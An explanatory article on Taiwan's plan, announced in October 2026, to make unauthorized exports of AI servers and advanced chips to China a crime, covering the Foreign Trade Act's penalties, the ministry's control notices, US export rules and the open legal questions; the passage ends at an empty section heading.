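# Taiwan's October 2026 plan to prosecute unauthorized exports of AI servers and chips to China

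## AI servers, export controls and Taiwan's place between the United States and China

Taiwan plans to add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled exports, which would make it a crime to send them to China without government permission. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed the plan in October 2026 but gave no starting date, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times) in *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reported that in early December the economy ministry was still studying wider controls and discussing them with companies.

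The United States has restricted sales of AI servers and chips to China since 2022, and most of this hardware is made in Taiwanese factories. But shipping an AI server from Taiwan to China in breach of the American rules is not in itself an offense in Taiwan. The October plan is meant to let Taiwan prosecute such shipments.

### AI chips, AI servers and the factories in Taiwan

An AI chip is a processor that can do a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones but has no chip factories. Its main manufacturer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

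An AI server is a computer built around several AI chips, often eight, and sold as a complete system for data centers. It also holds ordinary processors, memory, networking parts and cooling equipment. Operators link hundreds or thousands of servers to train a large model.

Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Taiwanese companies such as Asus and Compal build servers, and American server companies such as Super Micro have staff on the island. Taiwan does "the vast majority" of the world's AI hardware manufacturing, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

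Taiwan exported goods worth $78.48 billion in May 2026, 51.7% more than a year earlier. IntelliNews reported that exports of electronic components grew 56% and those of technology infrastructure grew 75.2%. Beatrice Tsai, the head of the government's statistics department, attributed the growth to foreign demand for AI hardware. The figures show how much the economy has come to depend on the AI hardware business, but they don't measure how many servers Taiwan exports because the categories include other goods.

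### How an export permit works

Export controls forbid sending certain goods abroad without government permission. Governments mostly use them for weapons and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Taiwan's *Foreign Trade Act* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2019) generally allows goods to be exported freely, but permits restrictions for reasons such as national defense or an international agreement. The relevant restrictions cover strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), which need a Taiwanese export permit because of what they are, who will receive them or how the buyer may use them.

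The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require exporters to apply for a permit before shipping. The exporter submits the sale documents and a document stating what the goods are for, which can be a certificate from the importing country's government or a written assurance from the foreign buyer or user. The exporter must declare truthfully who will use the goods and for what purpose.

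An ordinary permit lasts six months and can cover several shipments. Exporters can get a two-year permit for some destinations, or for regular sales to the same customer outside the restricted areas. A company with an officially recognized internal compliance program can get a three-year permit that covers many buyers in many countries. Under any permit, the exporter must keep the records for five years, and officials may ask where the goods eventually went.

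Much of this depends on the buyer's assurances, which a shell company can sign as easily as a real data center. The Associated Press reported that prosecutors in the August 2026 case, described in a later section, alleged that some defendants had set up fake websites and falsified information to get around export restrictions. A permit system therefore stops honest exporters when they apply, but dishonest ones have to be caught through inspection or investigation, and what they then face depends on the penalty.

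### Administrative penalties and criminal prosecution

Taiwan can punish breaches of trade rules through administrative penalties or criminal prosecution. Administrative penalties are fines, trading suspensions or the loss of exporter registration. The responsible ministry or its agency imposes them without a criminal trial, and the company can contest them afterwards in an administrative court. In a criminal case, a prosecutor brings the charge and judges decide guilt and sentence.

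Administrative and criminal penalties also differ in what the authorities have to prove. Carelessness is generally enough for an administrative penalty. Older court precedents did not require even that, but Taiwan's constitutional justices held in the Judicial Yuan's *J. Y. Interpretation No.275* (1991) that an authority may not punish someone who was neither deliberate nor negligent. A criminal conviction normally requires intent. Under the *Criminal Code of the Republic of China* (2022), negligence is a crime only where a statute specifically makes it one.

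Intent under the Code is broader than in everyday use, though. It covers a person who knowingly brings about the offense and one who foresees it and accepts it. A sales manager who realizes that a customer in Japan will pass the servers on to China, and sells them anyway, could fall into the second group even if he wanted only the commission. The prosecutor would still have to prove what he realized, and the messages between the parties and the false paperwork would be important evidence.

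An administrative penalty falls mainly on the business, while a criminal conviction can send an individual employee to prison. Among administrative penalties, a suspension can hurt a trading company far more than a fine. The maximum criminal penalty for export control offenses is five years in prison, a fine of NT$3 million, or both, according to Global Sanctions, a reference site on sanctions law. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* converts the fine to about $92,500. That is small compared with the price of high-end AI servers, so the prison term provides most of the deterrent.

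When one act breaks both criminal and administrative law, the criminal law takes precedence under Article 26 of the Administrative Penalty Act, quoted in *Criminal Sanctions and Administrative Sanction Intersection* (Cheng, 2019). Making an unauthorized export a crime therefore moves the case from the ministry to a court, which requires stronger evidence.

### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licenses for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with modified chips for the Chinese market, and in 2023 BIS extended the controls to those as well, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries, but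 the Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule, and BIS never enforced it. In April 2025 Washington imposed a license requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, but in August it approved sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, then Nvidia's second-best AI chip, in return for 25%. Later in 2026 BIS tightened the controls. On May 31 it issued guidance that sales to any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China require a license, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, explained. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,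 Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, and to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, describes the whole period as an expansion "in fits and starts". That seems fair, but the H200 decision was a real loosening, and it has an odd consequence for Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which put the decision into effect in January, provides for case-by-case review only of chips exported from the United States. For the same chips sent to China from anywhere else, BIS kept its presumption of denial, meaning that it will normally refuse a license. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to go to the United States for laboratory testing before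 it can be sent to a Chinese customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) adds that the government collects its 25% as an import tariff when the chip enters the United States.

### Why a breach of US rules is not a crime in Taiwan

The United States claims authority over exports well beyond its own territory. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 applies to foreign persons as well as Americans, and to re-exports from one foreign country to another. It also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal amount of American content. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese company that sends a server with restricted Nvidia chips to Shanghai without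 an American license can therefore break US law even if no one involved enters the United States. The US government can bring its own charges or cut the company off from American technology.

Taiwanese courts can convict people only of offenses under Taiwanese law, and no Taiwanese statute makes it a crime to break an American export regulation. *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times that June, said that Taiwan did not consider unauthorized exports of AI chips to China a crime. Officials could warn a seller about the American rules, but if the seller went ahead, prosecutors had to find another offense to charge, such as forging documents.

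According to IntelliNews, this limited the cases Taiwan could pursue, and the first known detentions of suspected chip smugglers, in May 2026, were on charges of falsifying documents. Those charges would not apply to a seller who truthfully declared a shipment of AI servers to a company in Shenzhen. If the buyer was on no Taiwanese blacklist and nothing pointed to a military use, that seller might have risked penalties only from the United States.

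Adding AI servers to the controlled goods would change this, because Taiwanese law would then require a Taiwanese permit to export them. An American decision could still matter. Under the SHTC regulations, if a controlled good was imported into Taiwan and the country it came from requires approval for re-export, the exporter normally has to submit that approval with the permit application. A missing American license could then block a Taiwanese permit. But the provision's wording covers imported goods, so it may not apply to a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan and that never left the island. For those chips, the ministry would have to rely on its own judgment of the buyer or write a new condition.

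### Who enforces the rules in Taiwan

The Ministry of Economic Affairs administers the Foreign Trade Act. It decides which goods and destinations are controlled and publishes the lists, and it has been consulting with the United States about advanced chips. To try to prevent violations, it held 18 sessions in 2026 to remind businesses of Taiwanese and foreign export rules and of the need to check their customers, Stan reported.

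The ministry's International Trade Administration issues permits and imposes administrative penalties. It was called the Bureau of Foreign Trade until 2023, and the official English text of the Act still uses that name. It also handles revisions of the control list, the part of the SHTC rules that names goods by technical description. In November 2025 it opened a 60-day preview period on adding 18 items, including quantum computers and advanced semiconductor equipment, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The ministry forms a task force with other agencies to determine whether doubtful shipments contain SHTC and to check where the goods are going and why.

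Customs officers, who belong to the finance ministry, check declarations and cargo at ports and airports, the last point in Taiwan where a server can be physically stopped. Under the Foreign Trade Act, they can also detain certain strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) on the economy ministry's behalf if someone tries to ship them through Taiwan to a restricted destination without permission. In the case that came to court in August 2026, customs officers seized 56 servers before they could leave Taiwan. The coast guard investigates smuggling along the coast and in the harbors. Its officers have police powers in criminal cases and work under prosecutors' direction.

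District prosecutors lead criminal investigations and decide whether to bring charges. In August, prosecutors in the northern port city of Keelung indicted managers from Taiwanese firms and from the local branches of international companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). They asked for the five-year maximum sentence for four of the defendants, but the judges can impose a lighter sentence or acquit.

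## What the minister announced and when the rules take effect

Kung gave the interview on October 12, 2026, and Bloomberg published its article four days later. According to 自由時報, which relayed the article in Chinese, Kung said Taiwan plans to add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods. He said that once the measure is in force, shipping the restricted hardware to China will be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. He also said some of Taiwan's controls will match American ones because of commitments Taiwan made in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed with the United States in February. He did not say when the measure would take effect.

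The third statement is the vaguest. In the English wording quoted by Tom's Hardware, Kung said that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones". The American rules also cover Chinese-owned buyers and some data centers outside China, so listing servers and chips would match only part of them. Kung did not say how much of the rest Taiwan would copy.

Bloomberg reported in October, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Taiwan was considering broader controls on AI chips that would apply to all customers in China. Taiwan currently restricts sales to specific blacklisted companies, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Kung confirmed that the goods would go on the list, but the reports do not show him confirming that the controls would apply to every customer in China.

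In practice the difference may be small. A control on goods applies to every buyer, so if AI servers need a permit for China, a supplier would need one to sell to a university in Wuhan as well as to Huawei. The effect would then depend on how the ministry decides on applications. It could refuse nearly all of them, or approve sales to, for example, a foreign company's factory in Shanghai. Listing a good does not ban its export, and Kung's reported statements concern shipments without permission.

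### From June to December

Bloomberg had first reported on June 9 that Taiwan was considering controls on all Chinese customers as part of its trade talks with the United States. In the version carried by the Taipei Times, one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Taiwan had agreed to follow the general direction of American policy. It would probably restrict chips above a certain level of processing power, as the United States does. But Taiwan had not fully decided how far to go, and officials still had to settle details before senior people on both sides could approve a deal.

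The ministry replied the same evening that it would strengthen its management of strategic high-tech commodities and keep talking with the American side about illegal transshipment, which means sending goods to their real destination through a third country. 自由時報 reported that the starting date was still under discussion. The reply was not a denial, which suggests that the ministry already expected some new measure. The ministry also published an updated entity list, which names the foreign organizations to which exports need a permit, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026). On June 11 the public broadcaster PTS reported that the ministry was negotiating joint export controls with the United States.

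On June 17, Kung told the legislature's Economics Committee that his ministry had begun amending the relevant laws and would act as quickly as possible. He said it could not settle the changes alone because they also concerned the national security authorities, the National Science and Technology Council and the Ministry of Finance, the Central News Agency (中央社) reported. The finance ministry's customs officers would have to recognize the newly controlled goods at the border.

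Kung was by then under pressure at home as well as from Washington. In March the Taipei Times had quoted Lai Chung-chiang, convener of the advocacy group Taiwan Economic Democracy Union, on the case of three people suspected of breaching the export rules. Lai said officials and prosecutors could do nothing about it because Taiwan had not listed China as a controlled area for high-end chips. Exporting strategic high-tech commodities to a controlled area without a permit is a crime, not only an administrative violation. Because China was not listed, the three risked only a fine under the Foreign Trade Act.

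On June 26 Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), joined the group at a press conference and said he would propose an amendment to the Act. The group had already held three press conferences that year to demand changes, according to 李 (2026) in *綠委偕民團再批經部未處理晶片走私制度漏洞 鍾佳濱：將提案修《貿易法》*.

In the legislature on July 1, Chung told Kung that Taiwan controlled exports to China of only 12 kinds of semiconductor equipment, while the list for other controlled areas had more than ten thousand items. Kung replied that the international environment had changed and that the ministry would review the 12 items and add to them as needed. But he said that amending the law involved several ministries' powers and that his own would study it further, as reported in 中央社's *立委籲修法加嚴晶片輸中 龔明鑫：將重新盤點清單* (2026). This was more cautious than his answer two weeks earlier, when he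 said the work was under way.

The October interview was therefore the first time in this sequence that Kung publicly named AI servers and advanced chips as goods Taiwan would list and said unauthorized shipments would become criminal. The process was still under way on December 6, when the ministry said it was studying wider controls on advanced chips and other high-tech goods and discussing the plans with companies. Stan reported that the ministry cited the trade agreement and the Foreign Trade Act as the basis for this work. Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal* also described an expansion under review.

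Eight weeks after Kung's October interview, the ministry was describing the controls as work in progress, and "studying" sounds weaker than what Kung had said. The ministry probably hasn't changed its mind, since it gave the same trade agreement as a reason and agencies normally talk to manufacturers before settling the technical details. It also had a reason to speak carefully that weekend, because Nvidia had disclosed two days earlier that it was rechecking some shipments in Taiwan.

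### A ministry notice or an amended law

Kung's statements in June and October point to different ways of making the change. The first was about amending laws, which requires a vote in the legislature, while the second was about adding goods to a list that the ministry publishes under its existing powers.

The legislature held a public hearing on the first option on November 2. DPP legislators had proposed a new Article 13-2 of the Foreign Trade Act, which would itself name certain integrated circuits, key materials for semiconductor wafers, components and manufacturing equipment. The bill would also raise the penalties, cover goods sent to China through third countries and require the confiscation of illegal profits. *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (許, 2026) reported that opinions differed. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, said the ministry could achieve the new article's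 purpose by widening its own notice and adding a list of high-tech goods for China.

The International Trade Administration seems to agree with him. According to 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *台灣討論擴大先進半導體對中國大陸出口管制* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that relays Taiwanese media, the Administration said the Act already authorizes it to publish the controlled goods and areas. It said it was studying wider controls on advanced semiconductors on that basis, while respecting the legislature's decision on the bill. Sputnik is a poor source on Taiwan's relations with China, but on this point its report fits both the Act and Lin's reading of it.

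The ministry can issue a notice more quickly than the legislature can amend the Act, and can revise it when chips or American rules change. A technical threshold written into the Act could be out of date within a year or two, and the legislature would have to vote again to change it. Wang Guo-chen, a researcher at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, told the hearing that the semiconductor supply chain was changing faster and that Taiwan needed rules that responded more quickly to world conditions.

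But a notice cannot change the penalties in the Act. The bill would allow up to ten years in prison, according to 俄羅斯衛星通訊社. The October coverage mentions five years, the maximum under the present law, which is another sign that Kung had a notice in mind. The ministry could also do both, listing the goods first and leaving the heavier penalties to the legislature.

許 explained that China is already a controlled area, but only for the 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment. To make shipping AI servers to China a crime, the ministry would have to add them both to the general control list and to the goods for which China counts as a controlled area.

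### The steps before a notice binds anyone

The ministry first has to write a technical description that lets an exporter or a customs officer tell from a product's specifications whether it needs a permit, because "AI server" is a commercial term and would not be enough by itself.

The ministry would then normally have to publish a draft, state its legal basis and give the public time to comment. Taiwan's Administrative Procedure Act requires these steps for binding regulations unless the matter is too urgent. If the ministry had published a draft for AI servers on December 7, the day after its statement, and allowed 60 days for comment, as it did for the additions proposed in November 2025, the comment period would have run until early February 2027.

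Only the final notice, once published, can bind exporters, and the ministry can change the draft after reading the comments. Under Taiwan's Central Regulation Standard Act, which governs regulations generally, a regulation takes effect on the date it specifies. If it specifies only that it applies from publication, it takes effect on the third day, counting the day of publication as the first. The issuing agency must also send the regulation to the legislature, which can review it. A bill would instead go through committee and three readings in the legislature before the president signs it into law.

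In 2025 Taiwan curbed chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over the location of its de facto embassy there, then reversed course two days later, according to the Taipei Times. The new controls on China have much stronger backing, including a trade agreement with Taiwan's main security partner, so a reversal that fast is unlikely. But the South Africa case shows that an announced restriction can be withdrawn quickly, which is one more reason to wait for the text of a final notice.

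Prosecutors will be able to use the new rule only against shipments made once the notice takes effect, because Taiwan's Criminal Code allows punishment only for acts that were offenses when committed. If a company openly ships AI servers to an unlisted buyer in China the day before that, prosecutors would again have to find another offense, such as falsifying documents.

Kung confirmed that Taiwan intends to criminalize unauthorized exports of AI servers and chips to China, but a reader who saw only some of the headlines could easily conclude that it had already done so. Tom's Hardware announced "strict new controls" and five-year prison terms, although it explained in the article that criminal charges would follow only after the controls took effect. IntelliNews used the present tense in its headline, *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China*.

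### What the ministry has yet to decide

The technical threshold is the largest open question besides the date. Bloomberg's source expected a limit based on processing power but gave no number. The US decides which chips to control using a measure called total processing performance (TPP). Taiwan could copy the American figure or set its own. If it copies the figure, it will have to decide whether to follow each time Washington changes its rules, as Washington did repeatedly for the chips that Nvidia made for China.

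The range of goods is also unsettled. Kung named AI servers and advanced chips, while the December statement referred to advanced chips and "other high-tech goods". The bill discussed in November, as PTS and Sputnik described it, lists integrated circuits, materials, components and equipment, but not servers. Whether a control on chips would also cover servers that contain them depends on the wording. This matters because Taiwan's smuggling cases have mostly involved complete servers.

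The ministry also plans to align Taiwan's rules with the American foreign direct product rule, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). Alignment could mean only that Taiwan lists the same chips and servers. It could also mean that Taiwan claims authority over some goods made abroad with Taiwanese technology, as the United States does with its own, which would be a much bigger step. Taiwanese companies have factories in several countries, and a server assembled in one of them may reach China without passing through a Taiwanese port, so an ordinary export permit would not cover the shipment.

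The ministry has not announced a transition period. Companies would want to know whether they could deliver servers that Chinese customers had ordered before the notice, and whether goods already at a port would need a permit. A long transition would let them complete existing contracts but also give smugglers time to ship more before the law changed. 俄羅斯衛星通訊社 reported that Kung said in July that wider controls would affect industry's interests and that several ministries would have to assess them.

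## How the Foreign Trade Act separates a fine from a prison term

Under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, the penalty for exporting strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) without a permit depends on whether the goods go to a controlled area. A ministry notice determines how the penalties apply to China.

### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 is the basis of the permit system. In the Ministry of Economic Affairs' English text of the Act, it also bars certain SHTC in transit to a controlled area from going through a Taiwanese port, bonded warehouse or free port unless the ministry has agreed.

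Article 13 of the Act leaves the lists of SHTC and controlled areas to the ministry, which must announce them in a public notice, publish them in a government bulletin and keep them on a free public website. The ministry can therefore make a lawful export a crime without any amendment to the Act.

### The penalties in Articles 27 to 27-2

Article 27 contains the criminal penalties. Under the amendment the president promulgated on December 25, 2019, the main offense is exporting SHTC to a controlled area without permission. It is also a crime to obtain a Taiwanese import certificate and then divert the goods to a controlled area before they reach Taiwan. The certificate assures a foreign government that the goods are going to Taiwan, so a dishonest trader could use one to get them released and then send them to Iran. The article also punishes anyone who imports SHTC and then, without permission,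 changes their declared use or user so that they are used to develop or produce weapons.

A court can impose up to five years in prison, a shorter detention that normally lasts less than 60 days, or a fine of up to NT$3 million. It can also combine the fine with either form of custody. If an employee, agent or representative commits the offense in the course of business, the court punishes that person and also fines the company up to NT$3 million.

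Article 27-1 adds an administrative penalty. The International Trade Administration suspends the exporter's right to export, import or both for one month to one year, or cancels its registration. The agency can choose between these penalties, but under the Chinese wording it must impose one. Under Article 9, a company that loses its registration cannot register again for two years.

Unlicensed exports to all other destinations fall under Article 27-2, which carries no prison term. The agency may fine the exporter between NT$60,000 and NT$3 million (about $1,850 to $92,500), suspend its trading for up to a year, cancel its registration, or impose no penalty.

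The maximum fine is thus the same whether or not the destination is a controlled area. Under Article 58 of the Criminal Code and Article 18 of the Administrative Penalty Act, either fine can exceed that maximum if the offender gained more than that from the deal. A criminal court therefore poses little more financial risk to a company than the ministry does. Kung's plan would mainly add risks for individuals, who could face prison and a criminal record. Prosecutors could also investigate the export itself, with searches and pre-trial detention.

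The maximum sentence is five years, so some offenders might avoid prison. Article 41 of the Criminal Code lets a court convert a sentence of six months or less into a payment of NT$1,000 to NT$3,000 a day if the offense carries no more than five years. A sales manager sentenced to six months could stay out of prison by paying at most about NT$550,000, or $17,000. The ten-year maximum in the bill from Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) legislators would rule out this conversion for the offenses it covers. That could matter more in practice than the longer term, since judges seldom have to impose the maximum.

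The five-year prison term has been in the Act since at least 2019. *工具機出口俄羅斯管制說明* (February 2024), a briefing on machine-tool exports to Russia, set out the same penalties for controlled areas. The October headlines about five-year sentences described an existing penalty that Taiwan plans to apply to more goods.

### Why China is only partly a controlled area

The ministry's 2022 notice, *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區*, names six controlled areas: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and mainland China. But it then limits the entry for China to twelve types of equipment for making chips on silicon wafers:

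- chemical-mechanical polishers
- photoresist strippers
- photoresist developers
- rapid thermal processing machines
- deposition equipment
- cleaning equipment
- dryers
- electron microscopes
- etchers
- ion implanters
- photoresist coaters
- lithography equipment

Finished chips and servers are not among them. Under the notice, the rules for uncontrolled areas apply to all other SHTC sent to the mainland. A Taiwanese company's manager can go to prison if the company ships an etching machine to Shanghai without a permit, but if it ships some other listed good to the same customer without one, the company risks a fine, just as it would for a shipment to Vietnam.

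The DPP legislator Chung Chia-pin offered an explanation for this when he questioned Kung on June 17, as 廖 (2026) reported for the broadcaster SETN in *鍾佳濱痛斥台灣晶片出口中國未管制 龔明鑫說明！*. He said Taiwanese manufacturers had set up factories in China, where workers assembled chips into products for the American market. Controlling chips would have hurt that business, but Taiwan did not want China to acquire wafer-making technology, so it controlled the machines.

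An undated Seatrade Maritime News report on an earlier easing of high-tech exports to China fits this account. The ministry pointed out at the time that the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea had left China off their own ban lists. Officials stressed that manufacturers would still face penalties for exporting the twelve categories of equipment without permission. The narrow entry for China therefore looks like a deliberate compromise from a period of friendlier trade, although "loophole", as critics now call it, is a fair description of its effect.

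Kung told Chung that Taiwan follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some 40 countries coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. The arrangement explains how Taiwan chooses many of the goods on its list, but not why China is a controlled area for so few of them, because each member decides on its own permits and penalties.

Taiwan also strictly controls goods bound for Russia, but most violations carry no prison term. The 2022 notice lists high-tech goods that need a permit for Russia, and the ministry later extended the list to Belarus. Although Taiwan introduced the list in response to a war, it did not make Russia one of the six controlled areas. A company that sends a listed machine tool to Moscow without a permit therefore risks an administrative penalty under Article 27-2.

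### Whether the limit still applies

The ministry has revised parts of the notice since 2022, but apparently not the limit for China. In January, the accounting firm EY (2026), in *安永稅務焦點*, still described China as a controlled area only for the twelve types of equipment. The following month the ministry changed which goods need a permit by updating its lists of dual-use and military goods, effective February 11, according to Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei* (2025). Chung and Kung were still discussing the same twelve items in the legislature in June and July, and coverage of the November 2 hearing again described China as a controlled area only for those items.

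The economy ministry (經濟部) amended the notice again on November 5. Its register entry mentions only the lists of sensitive goods for North Korea and Iran, and records no change to the controlled areas. A month later the ministry said it was still studying wider controls on advanced chips. It is very unlikely to have said this if it had already made China a controlled area for those chips, so the limit almost certainly still applied in early December 2026.

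### One server in three legal situations

Suppose a Taiwanese company sends an AI server directly to an ordinary cloud-computing company in Shenzhen. The buyer is not on Taiwan's entity list, and nothing about the sale suggests a weapons or military purpose, so the catch-all rule doesn't apply either. The exporter describes the server truthfully to customs but has no Taiwanese permit. The penalty then depends on which of its changes the ministry has made.

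| Status of the server in the ministry's notice | Taiwanese permit | Penalty for exporting without one |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the control list | Not needed | None under Articles 27 to 27-2 |
| On the control list, but China is not a controlled area for it | Needed | Fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, trading suspension or deregistration |
| On the control list, and China is a controlled area for it | Needed | Up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million, or both; a separate fine for the company, plus suspension or deregistration |

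It is not entirely clear whether any AI servers are already on the list. Kung's plan to add them implies that at least some are not. But 廖 reported that smuggling high-end chips to China leads to a fine in Taiwan, which can be true only if those chips already need a permit. Both accounts could be right for different products. The Wassenaar list includes computers above a certain speed, so some powerful servers may already be covered by Taiwan's list while others are not. EY notes that an exporter who is unsure can ask the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a government-backed laboratory, to classify a product. Whether or not a server is listed, exporting it to a buyer in China would not itself lead to prison under the present notice, as long as nothing else is wrong with the sale.

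Quantum computers probably show what would happen if the ministry changed only the control list. They were among 18 items the ministry proposed adding in November 2025, the Taipei Times reported, and the update took effect in February. A Taiwanese company now needs a permit to send a listed quantum computer to China. But a quantum computer is not one of the twelve types of chipmaking equipment, so if the company ships it without a permit, Article 27-2 applies and nobody faces prison for the export.

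The same would be true of AI servers. Kung spoke of a crime, so he must have meant that the ministry would also change China's status, though the report in 自由時報 mentions only the list.

Making China a controlled area for AI servers would also affect companies that follow the rules. Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' SHTC regulations, exporters can submit fewer documents for some sales to uncontrolled areas. If the buyer and end user is a university, for example, the exporter must still submit the sale papers and other supporting documents, but not the usual certificate or written assurance of what the goods are for. As long as China remains an uncontrolled area for AI servers, this exception could cover sales to Chinese universities even after the servers go on the list, which would be odd because universities can do military research. Making China a controlled area for servers would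 end the exception.

The rules on goods in transit would change too. A server built in another country would need Taiwan's permission to pass through a Taiwanese port on its way to mainland China. The authorities could detain a server shipped without permission and, under Article 27-2, confiscate it. Today, for shipments to China, these transit rules cover only the twelve types of equipment.

The notice uses the term "mainland area" (大陸地區), which in Taiwanese law normally excludes Hong Kong and Macau. If the notice follows that usage, Hong Kong would be an uncontrolled area, and an exporter that sells a server to a real user there would risk only a fine even after the change. The ministry could include Hong Kong and Macau by naming them in the notice. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to show that a shipment to Hong Kong was meant for the mainland.

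### Whether the legislature has to act

The basic change requires only a notice. The ministry has already used Article 13 to make China a controlled area for twelve types of equipment, and nothing in the article prevents it from adding a thirteenth.

Article 5 lets the ministry propose a ban or controls on trade with a particular country for reasons of national security. The cabinet must approve the measure, and the government must submit it to the legislature for ratification within a month of publishing it. Article 6 allows temporary suspensions of trade, for example when national security is in danger or international cooperation calls for it, and these also need ratification. Neither article would serve Kung's purpose well, because Article 28 punishes violations of such measures only with warnings, fines, trading suspensions and, in serious cases, deregistration. Oddly, the ministry can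 widen the scope of a five-year prison term by notice, but it needs the legislature's approval for these measures, which carry no prison term.

A defendant could challenge this in court. In Interpretation No. 680 (2010), Taiwan's constitutional justices struck down part of the Smuggling Penalty Act, which made it a crime to smuggle "controlled items" and let the cabinet decide what those were. The justices found that the legislature had not stated the purpose, content and scope of that power clearly enough, and gave it up to two years to fix the law. Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act is more specific because it limits the ministry to strategic high-tech goods and names national security and international cooperation as purposes. An AI server that can train military models fits that description fairly well, so a challenge would probably fail. But "strategic high-tech" is a broad phrase,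 and a challenge would be stronger if the ministry used it to control ordinary electronics.

The ministry also has to choose how to change China's status. It could add AI servers and chips to the existing twelve types, or write a separate list for China, as the law professor Lin Ching-fu suggested at the November hearing. It could also delete the limit and make China a controlled area for all SHTC. That would be the simplest wording, but Chung said the list for other controlled areas has more than ten thousand items. Companies on both sides of the strait trade many of these goods for civilian use, and exporting any of them without a permit could then become a criminal matter. A short list of chips and servers seems much more likely.

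The February update is a rough guide to how long such a change takes. It took effect 86 days after the ministry announced it on November 17, 2025, including the preview period. The November 5 changes to the North Korean and Iranian lists took effect the day the ministry announced them. A preview period seems likely for AI servers because they matter far more to Taiwan's economy than the goods on those two lists, but the ministry could bring the rule into force as soon as it settles the text.

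Heavier penalties or new offenses would still require legislation. The legislature could also write the controlled goods into the Act, as the DPP bill would, making it harder for a later government to remove them quietly. Under Article 7, a trade pact that requires a change in Taiwanese law takes effect only after the legislature completes its procedures. This gives the ministry another reason to use a notice where it can, since a notice lets it carry out a promise to Washington without waiting for a vote.

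### What prosecutors would have to prove

Article 27 does not mention a state of mind, so the Criminal Code's general rule applies and prosecutors must prove intent. For a shipment to mainland China, they would have to show that the defendant knew what kind of product it was, where it was going and that it had no permit, or at least foresaw these facts and accepted them. They would not normally have to show that the defendant had read the notice. Under Article 16 of the Criminal Code, ignorance of the law excuses a defendant only if it was justified and unavoidable, although a court can reduce the sentence in other cases.

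When a company ships directly to China, most of the evidence would be in its own files. The invoice names the model, the specification sheet gives its performance, and the customs declaration names the destination. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the buyer had military links, because exports to any buyer would need a permit. Cases are harder when the documents show a different product or country.

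Prosecutors could also have difficulty if customs officers stop a server at the port, because the defense could argue that nobody has exported it yet. Article 27 has no clause on attempts, and Article 25 of the Criminal Code allows punishment for an attempt only where a statute specifically provides for it. Prosecutors might reply that the exporter completed the offense by handing the goods over for shipment. The question matters in practice because customs officers in the August case seized servers before they could leave Taiwan. The legislature could settle it by adding a clause on attempts, but the ministry cannot add one by notice.

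On a literal reading of the Act, a careless exporter could escape a fine if China is a controlled area for its goods. Suppose a company misreads the technical threshold and honestly believes that its server needs no permit. If China is an uncontrolled area for the server, the ministry can fine the company for negligence under Article 27-2. If China is a controlled area, Article 27-2 does not apply to the shipment, and without intent there is no crime under Article 27. The company could still face suspension or deregistration under Article 27-1, which depends on the unauthorized export and does not mention a conviction.

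A company might also get a permit by lying about the buyer. Article 17 forbids traders to obtain permits by fraud, but Article 28 punishes this only with administrative penalties, including a fine of up to NT$3 million. Article 27 punishes exports "without permission" (未經許可) and does not state whether a permit obtained by fraud counts as permission. If the courts decided that it did, prosecutors would have to rely on document offenses again, even with AI servers on the list and China a controlled area for them.

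## From listing companies to listing goods

Whether a Taiwanese company needs a permit to sell an AI server in China now depends mostly on the buyer, under the entity list and the catch-all rule. Kung's plan would base the requirement on the server itself.

### The entity list and the Huawei and SMIC listing

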